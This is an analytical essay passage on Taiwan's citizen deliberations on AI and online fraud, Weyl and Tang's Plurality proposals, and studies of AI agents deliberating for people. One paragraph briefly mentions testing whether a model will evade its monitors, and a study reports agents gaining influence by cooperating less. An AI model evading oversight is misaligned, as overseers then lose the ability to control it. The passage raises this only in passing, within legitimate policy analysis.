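The cabinet was by then drafting an Artificial Intelligence Basic Act. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Alignment Assemblies* presents the deliberations as a way for citizens to shape AI's direction during the drafting, and a ministry page in Chinese says the ministry hoped they would give policymakers important information. Jia-Wei Cui, who was working with vTaiwan, told Tang that the volunteers wanted to consult the public once the government released a draft. vTaiwan held a consultation on AI regulation in December 2024, the small one that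 Yang and Bachmann studied. These hopes and plans do not show that officials added, dropped or rewrote any provision of the Act because of what participants said.

### The assembly of March 2024

The deliberation Tang cites most often took place online on the afternoon of March 23, 2024. The ministry commissioned National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University to run it with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. They used deliberative polling, in which a random sample of people answers a questionnaire, discusses the issues with help from briefing materials and experts, and then answers the questionnaire again.

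According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' official report, *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and received 1,760 valid responses, a little under 1 percent. The organizers chose a sample of the respondents by gender, age and region, and 447 people attended both sessions in 44 groups of about ten. Twelve of the groups consisted of people who worked in digital industries. Liu (2024) reports in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* that 436 people stayed throughout and completed both questionnaires.

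With weighting, this group was close to the wider population in age, gender and region, and Tang has called it "statistically the same as the wider polity". But 88 percent of participants had at least a college education, and 93 percent needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with the organizers' target of 54 percent. People who are uncomfortable online were probably underrepresented, and some of them may be easier targets for scams.

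In the small groups, Stanford's software managed the speaking order and time limits, encouraged quiet members to talk, guarded against inappropriate language and produced live transcripts. The official report does not mention AI-written summaries like those of 2023. Each group proposed questions for a panel of experts, and the participants rated policy options that the organizers had prepared. Tang describes a more open process, in which someone with an idea had to convince the nine others at the table before it went further.

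The topic was how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", which covers false and misleading content in general. Participants scored each proposal from 0 to 10, and the organizers counted 6 or more as support.

| Proposal | Support afterwards | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should make users label AI-generated content | 89.7% | −2.5 |
| Platforms should detect AI-generated content | 89% | +2.6 |
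| Government should bear primary responsibility | 86.2% | −1.0 |
| Government should impose heavy fines for harmful misuse of AI | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility | 85.3% | −3.2 |
| Government should suspend AI systems that break the standards | 83.5% | −6.9 |
| Platforms should disclose their algorithms | 55.6% | −27.5 |

Most of these proposals were already popular, and discussion made people slightly more cautious about them. The government would have learned nearly the same thing about labels and fines from an ordinary opinion poll. The assembly added the most information on algorithms, where support for disclosure fell from 83 to 56 percent. It did not settle whether platforms or the government should lead, since large majorities gave each of them "primary" responsibility.

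The results were not binding, but the ministry said they would provide "important references" for policy and discussed them with international AI companies on April 17. The companies were positive about submitting their language models to the ministry's new evaluation center, but the official report records no firm commitment.

### How much of the fraud law came from the assembly

Tang has since credited the assembly with much more. She says participants discussed digital signatures, liability for investment scams and slower connections for TikTok if it refused the liability rules. According to Tang, three ideas survived the final vote, more than 85 percent of participants were happy with the bundle, the rest could live with it, and it became law as a result.

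The official report lists no vote on advertisers' signatures, liability for scams, slowing connections or any bundle of the three. Several of the separate questions did get about 85 percent, which may be where Tang's figure comes from. Soon afterwards, she said in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students* that the participants favored signatures for advertising and more oversight of platforms, so they may well have discussed signatures in small groups without voting on them.

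On March 22, the day before the assembly, the Taipei Times (2024) reported that the Ministry of the Interior was already drafting a special anti-fraud law and planned to send it to the legislature in late April. An opposition legislator had recently shown the premier two fake videos in parliament and asked which one was fake. Tang's claim that the assembly's support "convinced the parliament" is harder to accept because at least some legislators were already worried about AI-generated deception.

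Some of the law's main provisions extended rules that already existed. In 2023, Taiwan had ordered platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products, according to a Reuters investigation of internal Meta documents (Carrier Management, 2025). By that October, platforms had to remove suspected fraudulent investment ads within 24 hours of a police notice or pay a fine (Taipei Times, 2023). According to the Meta documents, regulators had given Meta more time to comply with the 2023 rules and were frustrated with the results, which may explain why verification later became universal.

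The cabinet approved the new bill on May 9, 2024, and the legislature passed it on July 12. According to *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide by the law firm Winkler Partners, platforms must verify who places and pays for each ad and remove suspected scams within 24 hours of learning of them. Platforms that fail in their duties over suspected scam ads may share liability for victims' losses. For serious or persistent violations, the government can restrict a platform's traffic or block access to it. The law allows platforms to verify advertisers by digital signature but does not require it, since they can instead use a one-time password or a bank account check.

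The deepfake rule, which requires ads to disclose any AI-generated likeness of a person, is the closest to the assembly's recorded views. Nearly 90 percent of participants had supported labels for AI-generated content. Even for this rule, the official report says only that the assembly's opinions "correspond" to the draft law. The assembly may have given ministers useful confidence that strict rules would be popular as they prepared to confront Meta and Google, but the record does not show that any of the provisions originated with the assembly.

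Tang also links the assembly to a law on electronic signatures that passed in May 2024. The Ministry of Digital Affairs attributed the reform to the age of the existing act, in force since 2002, and the growing use of electronic documents.

### What the law did to scam advertising

The requirement to verify all advertisers took effect on January 1, 2025, and applied to Google, Meta, TikTok and the owner of the messaging app LINE. Meta's staff calculated that the fines for ignoring it would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, and Meta rushed to comply. According to the Taipei Times (2025), a reporter who later tried to place test scam ads on Meta's platforms could not place them in Taiwan.

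The digital ministry told Reuters that the stricter rules had cut investment scam ads by 96 percent and ads impersonating people by 94 percent. Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore found that verification immediately reduced scam ads by at most 29 percent. Both sets of figures may be right, because the ministry's figures cover particular kinds of ad over a longer period. During that period, the government also scanned Meta's ads with its own AI system, opened a portal for public reports and fined Meta four times. The difference suggests that verifying advertisers accounts for only part of the fall.

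Mashdigi reported that, according to police data cited by Meta, cases of fake-investment fraud and the losses from them had both fallen by more than 70 percent since August 2024. These figures do not separate the law's effect from that of other police work.

Tang has called the problem of deepfake investment scams "all but solved" in Taiwan, but scams in general remain a problem. In the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Taiwan’s 2025 misinformation survey*, 75 percent of respondents said they had received suspicious messages about investments, which can arrive by chat as well as in ads. In September 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs was still pressing platforms to act on private messages, friend requests and fake accounts, as scammers kept changing their methods.

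Part of the improvement came from ads moving to other countries. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same ads more often to people elsewhere. According to an internal document from March 2025, the revenue moved to the remaining countries and the harm would move with it.

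## What Weyl proposes for AI, and whether Taiwan's experience supports it

In *Plurality* (2024), Weyl and Tang propose a path between centralized AI governance and techno-libertarianism, which trusts markets and code, such as blockchains, to coordinate people with little help from government. In the chapter *A Widening Gulf*, they argue that both directions have hurt democracy, because AI has given more control to the few companies and governments with enough data and money to train large models, and blockchains have fed speculation and polarization. They concede that the evidence for some of these charges is imperfect. In a January 2024 essay for the Journal of Democracy, Weyl warned that advanced AI could cause democracies to lose control of key functions of the state, or could leave a few people with most of the political and economic power.

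### Public money, taxes and a say in the companies

In *Plurality*'s *Policy* chapter, Weyl and Tang ask governments and charities to spend about 1 percent of GDP on digital research, standards and infrastructure. That is nearly $1 trillion a year worldwide, which they estimate is at least a hundred times current public investment. Much of it would go to open-source projects and nonprofits. They model the proposal partly on ARPA, the American defense agency that financed the early internet by giving university labs a common goal and letting them compete over how to reach it. They also draw on Taiwan, where the Presidential Hackathon helped citizens' air and water sensors grow into a program with $160 million of public investment. The sensor program is decent evidence that a government can scale up a civic project. But sensors are cheap and engineers already know how to make them, so the program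 is weak evidence that public money could match the companies building the most capable AI models.

Weyl and Tang list six taxes to raise the money. One, a common ownership tax based on an idea from *Radical Markets*, would fall on the largest holders of computing power. The owner declares a price for its chips, pays a percentage of that price every year, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. If the rate were 5 percent, for example, a company that declared $10 billion would owe $500 million a year. Declaring a lower price would reduce the tax but let a rival buy the chips for less.

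Weyl and Tang hope this would discourage companies from accumulating enough computing power to train dangerous models outside public oversight. A flat tax might do the opposite, since it moves chips to whoever values them most, which may well be the biggest AI company. Preventing concentration would therefore depend mostly on the higher rate for large owners, or exemption for small ones, that Weyl and Tang attach to the tax. They think taxes like these could plausibly pay for the program but give no revenue estimate.

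AI developers would have to share control as well as revenue. Weyl and Tang want public investment to come with agreements that give the public a say in how companies run their platforms, much as utility boards once gave local communities some control over private power companies. Instead of imposing other penalties, antitrust authorities could sometimes require a company to give workers, suppliers and customers a vote. People whose work trains a model would bargain for payment through data coalitions, which would have legal protection like that of unions. Alignment assemblies would help choose the goals of public technology.

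The book is less critical of the leading laboratories than *How AI Fails Us* was. Weyl and Tang describe OpenAI and Anthropic as companies with a declared public mission and want policy to produce more such organizations. They leave open whether the two companies have lived up to that mission.

### Condensing large conversations

In the *Augmented Deliberation* chapter of *Plurality*, Weyl and Tang argue that language models could make "broad listening" possible, letting one person listen to millions as broadcasting lets one person speak to millions. Polis handles large numbers of people by limiting them to short statements and votes. In the system Weyl and Tang imagine, people would write freely and a model would condense their comments for everyone else. The model would look for agreement in what people meant as well as in how they voted.

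Weyl and Tang's main electoral example is Takahiro Anno, a little-known candidate for governor of Tokyo in 2024. He published his manifesto online and used Talk to the City to map the public's reactions. People proposed 104 changes in 15 days, and he adopted 85 of them. An AI avatar of Anno answered about 7,400 questions. He finished fifth with more than 150,000 votes, 2.3 percent of the total. Weyl and Tang take this as a sign that methods like Taiwan's can work in elections. The campaign shows that a candidate can process a lot of advice quickly, but Anno may have owed his votes to its novelty.

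Anyone with the voting data can recompute a Polis score, whereas a model's summary of thousands of comments is much harder to check. Weyl and Tang accept that this could make the summaries less legitimate than votes, and they want other institutions to act as a check on them. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation.

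Weyl and Tang also overstate how much AI companies have already used public input. They write that Anthropic used Polis to source the constitution of Claude 3, a commercial model. In fact, Anthropic used the public's constitution only for an experimental model, and Claude 3's constitution includes just one principle from the exercise, on disability rights.

### Ranking posts by what unites people

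Most social media platforms rank posts by engagement, so they favor whatever keeps people clicking. Weyl and Tang would use bridging instead. Their largest working example is Community Notes, the system on X in which users write and rate corrections to misleading posts. In simplified form, it predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the average rating, and *i*ᵤ measures how generously the user rates notes. The two *f* terms place the user and the note on a spectrum of opinion that in practice usually runs from left to right. If only one side likes a note, the product of the *f* terms accounts for its support, and *i*ₙ stays low. X shows the note to everyone only if *i*ₙ is high, which generally requires approval from people who usually disagree.

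Weyl and several co-authors extended this idea in Community by Design (2025), a plan for redesigning social media. They call the consensus score in Polis "largely ad hoc" and object that existing systems look for agreement within one audience at a time, although people belong to many communities at once. Their platform would detect communities from stated memberships and from patterns in what people like or dislike. A community would become active only after a legitimate representative came forward and enough of the people in it agreed to join.

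Each post would carry a label showing its place in a community. One label might tell readers that Americans agree on something, another that Americans are debating it, with a link to the other side. The platform would then divide a person's attention among posts in proportion to this weight:

$$w(m)=\lambda_p\,\psi_p(m)+\sum_c d_c\,\lambda_c\,\psi_c(m)$$

The score ψ is high when a post *m* interests a community *c* and either unites it or clearly represents one side of a division within it. The first part of the formula scores the post in the same way for the person *p*, whose own loyalties may conflict. The term *d* is the person's devotion to the community. Communities and individuals set λ, the weight the algorithm gives them, and those who set it higher pay for more of what appears in the feed.

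Suppose, leaving out the personal term, that a woman's devotion is 0.6 to her city and 0.4 to her church. One post scores 0.5 with the city, another scores 0.6 with the church, and each scores zero with the other community. If both communities set λ at 1, the posts' weights are 0.30 and 0.24, so the city's post gets 56 percent of her attention. If the church doubles its λ, the church's post gets 62 percent.

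Money would therefore come from communities that want to stay united, from subscribers, and from advertisers that communities or individuals had accepted. Weyl and his co-authors propose subsidies for poor and emerging communities but leave the details open. Without subsidies, rich communities could buy more of their members' attention. A national government could be the natural representative of its country's community, and an authoritarian one would want to pay to define what unites the nation. Weyl and his co-authors would let members vote out a representative, but they acknowledge that the whole system is speculative and untested. Stronger communities are also not always better, and they cite research finding that the Nazi party grew faster in parts of Weimar Germany with more social capital.

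For AI, the plan would let communities bargain collectively over the use of their posts as training data. Communities would also set the rules under which models summarize debates and find hidden agreement. Weyl and his co-authors want people to treat large models as maps of human relationships, which is nearly the opposite of treating them as independent minds.

### Weyl's position at the end of 2025, and Tang's own proposals

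Weyl developed that idea in two lectures. On November 19, 2025, he told an audience at Harvard that superintelligence already exists in corporations, democracies and religions, which can do things no individual can. *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) reports his argument that digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because the systems then lose the feedback that keeps them stable. He also said such systems are not useful, but mathematical results the following year made that claim hard to maintain. He presented Polis as a cure for attempts to polarize a society, and he dismissed the AI race between East and West by comparing it to a race toward a wall, in which the driver who swerves wins.

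At Columbia on December 1, Weyl again used Taiwan as his counterexample. According to the Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here and It's Social*, he warned that AI trained on a fractured public debate inherits its instability. He asked researchers to test bridging algorithms in different political settings and work on aligning models with many groups at once. He offered a research program and a view of what AI is for, but neither lecture, as reported, included a plan for licensing models, pausing their training or deciding who may build them.

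Tang's recent proposals overlap with Weyl's but are her own. She has developed one of them, Civic AI, with the Oxford ethicist Caroline Green. It draws on the ethics of care, a school of moral philosophy that starts from people's dependence on one another. Tang and Green favor many small systems, each answerable to a particular community, over one general system that a company aligns centrally.

Tang also co-wrote *Conversation Networks* (Roy, Lessig and Tang, 2025), which proposes networks that pass excerpts of recorded group discussions from one community to another. AI would transcribe the recordings, organize them and spot patterns, while people would interpret them. The paper suggests adding such recordings to vTaiwan, so that participants could hear discussions they had not attended.

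### From Taiwan's rules to frontier AI

Taiwan's consultations dealt with narrow subjects in one country. AI companies train their models elsewhere, sell them across borders and release new ones quickly. Speed is the lesser problem, since Taiwan's company law took only three months from the start of consultation to passage. To address scale, Weyl and Tang propose building shared standards through networks of digital ministries and civic groups, as engineers did for the internet. But internet standards spread because nearly everyone gained from adopting them, while an AI company may gain from ignoring a limit that its rivals accept. A small country acting alone also has limited reach. Taiwan's advertising law changed what Meta did in Taiwan, but some of the blocked ads moved to other countries. Taiwan's experience therefore supports national deliberation about how people use AI much better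 than it supports control over how companies train it.

Bridging can also produce agreement by avoiding the real dispute. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, an essay on the blog Programmable Mutter, complains that many people in AI would like a democracy without the politics. Parties and movements exist partly because some conflicts have losers. Weyl and Tang reply that bridging systems can help people find new allies and organize around new disagreements, and that democracy needs productive conflict as well as consensus. Taiwan's consultation on caning gives them some support, because it turned an argument about punishment into practical work on preventing drunk driving. It would be harder to do the same with a decision about whether to stop training more powerful AI models. People who disagree about stopping may all agree that AI should be safe, but a legislature or a treaty would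 still have to settle whether to stop.

Nobody elected the volunteers who took part in vTaiwan, and people with time and technical interests were more likely to join. Random selection is the usual way to correct that skew, and Taiwan used it for the 2024 assembly on online fraud and misinformation, though the participants were still unusually well educated. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes a three-way conflict between broad participation, serious discussion and political equality, which random selection doesn't resolve. A random sample of a few hundred people can discuss a question seriously on equal terms, but almost nobody else takes part. Tang's advice to OpenAI, to let anyone set the agenda and have a random group deliberate, is a sensible compromise. Although a random sample resembles the public, the public hasn't authorized it, so an elected body still needs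 to approve its conclusions.

The Programmable Mutter essay warns that AI developers may want democratic tools for the legitimacy they bring, without real accountability. Companies can consult the public and do nothing. One reply, in a transcript on SayIt, where Tang publishes her conversations, is to find a partner who promises in advance to answer the results point by point. The example given is Bowling Green, Kentucky, where local developers and museum curators made that promise about a plan for the city in 2050. Such a promise makes it embarrassing for a company to stay silent, but the company can answer every point and still refuse to act. vTaiwan's results did not bind the government either. Meta complied with Taiwan's advertising law because of the state's fines. Weyl and Tang's proposals to tie public money and antitrust settlements to voting rights are a better reply, but no government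 has tried them on a leading AI company.

Public opinion also cannot establish whether a model will evade its monitors or help someone build a weapon, so specialists have to test for that. The public can decide how much risk to accept, who should bear it, and what a company must prove before it releases a model. The 2024 assembly offers modest support for dividing the work this way. After participants questioned experts, support for forcing platforms to disclose their algorithms fell by more than 25 percentage points. Participants could evidently follow a technical argument, though the shift does not prove that their new views were more accurate. The two roles also overlap, because anyone setting a limit on risk has to know what the tests can detect, and the companies often know the most about that.

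### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Tang address the problems of scale and trust in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Eleven days before publication, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly and promised to give independent evaluators continuing access to Anthropic's systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon agreed. Landemore and Tang doubt that such promises can stop the race, because the American and Chinese governments each fear that slowing down would give the other an advantage.

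They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory named after a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any hunter can leave to catch a hare. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag to a hare, so a hunter leaves only for fear that someone else will.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company gains 4 if everyone slows down, 3 if it races, and 0 if it slows down while someone else races. Slowing down is the better choice only if the company thinks there is more than a 75 percent chance that all its rivals will do the same. With five rivals, each 95 percent likely to keep its word independently of the others, the chance is about 77 percent. With six, it is about 74 percent, and the agreement fails. Better information about what rivals are doing could prevent that failure.

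Landemore and Tang say this assurance requires verification and a witness all sides trust. The new evaluators could help with verification, but the companies engage them and set the risk thresholds they use, so a rival government has little reason to be reassured. An assembly independent of companies and governments could be a more credible witness.

The argument depends on the payoffs. If racing while everyone else slows down were worth 5 in the example, a company would race even if it trusted its rivals completely, and no witness could change that. Landemore and Tang reject this version because a temporary lead might end in ruin for everyone, including the leader. A government that expects to control very powerful AI may disagree. Persuading it would take evidence about the danger more than about its rivals.

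Like Taiwan's consultations, the proposal assumes that ordinary people can deliberate about technology, but its assembly would aim for a representative membership, whereas vTaiwan relied on volunteers. When Taiwan's consultations worked, it was because the government had asked for advice and could turn it into law. An assembly independent of every government would lack that advantage and would have to persuade the American and Chinese governments to cooperate.

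### Agents that deliberate for people

Researchers at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind tested another way to expand participation. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), AI agents interview people and then argue on their behalf in a group, while another AI model drafts a policy and revises it as the discussion proceeds. A person could take part in many more debates this way, including some that depend on information a company cannot make public.

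Anthis and colleagues first ran 1,000 discussions with simulated people about how to govern large groups of AI agents. The simulated people agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. To force real choices, the researchers then made them divide a fixed budget among four priorities. A fixed budget would also be useful in Polis consultations, where people can approve every attractive statement without giving anything up.

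They measured a person's influence by how closely the group's budget matched the person's own:

$$S=100-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\left|b_k-g_k\right|$$

The terms *b* and *g* are the percentages that the person and the group give to each priority. Someone who wanted a 40–30–20–10 split and got four equal shares would score 80. In 5,947 simulated discussions, agents gained influence when instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. Among the five models tested, agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large had the least. Polis gives each participant an equal vote on a statement, but with agents, a person with better instructions or a better model could get more of what they want.

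The researchers then asked 746 people to try three methods. Most preferred to take part themselves, but they liked having an agent more than giving their views to a single AI model that wrote the policy alone. Agents closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82 percent of the gap in fairness. But "direct participation" meant one person talking with four AI agents, so the study did not compare agents with a discussion among people, which is what Taiwan's face-to-face meetings and 2024 assembly offered. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input without replacing it.

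Tang has been wary of going further. Roy and colleagues ask whether an "Avatar State", in which an AI speaks for every citizen, would hand power to whoever controls the AI. They want AI to refuse tasks that require judging what other people feel or want, which is much of a representative agent's job. In *Plurality*, Weyl and Tang were more open to the idea and suggested that a model trained on a community's words could assist or check its human representative. In *From The Renovator's Editorial Board*, Tang has since introduced an essay by her personal AI agent, though writing an essay is different from voting on someone's behalf.

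The experiment with 746 people also found that participants changed their views on policy more when they joined the discussion themselves than when an agent took their place. This drawback of using agents matters for the Taiwanese approach.
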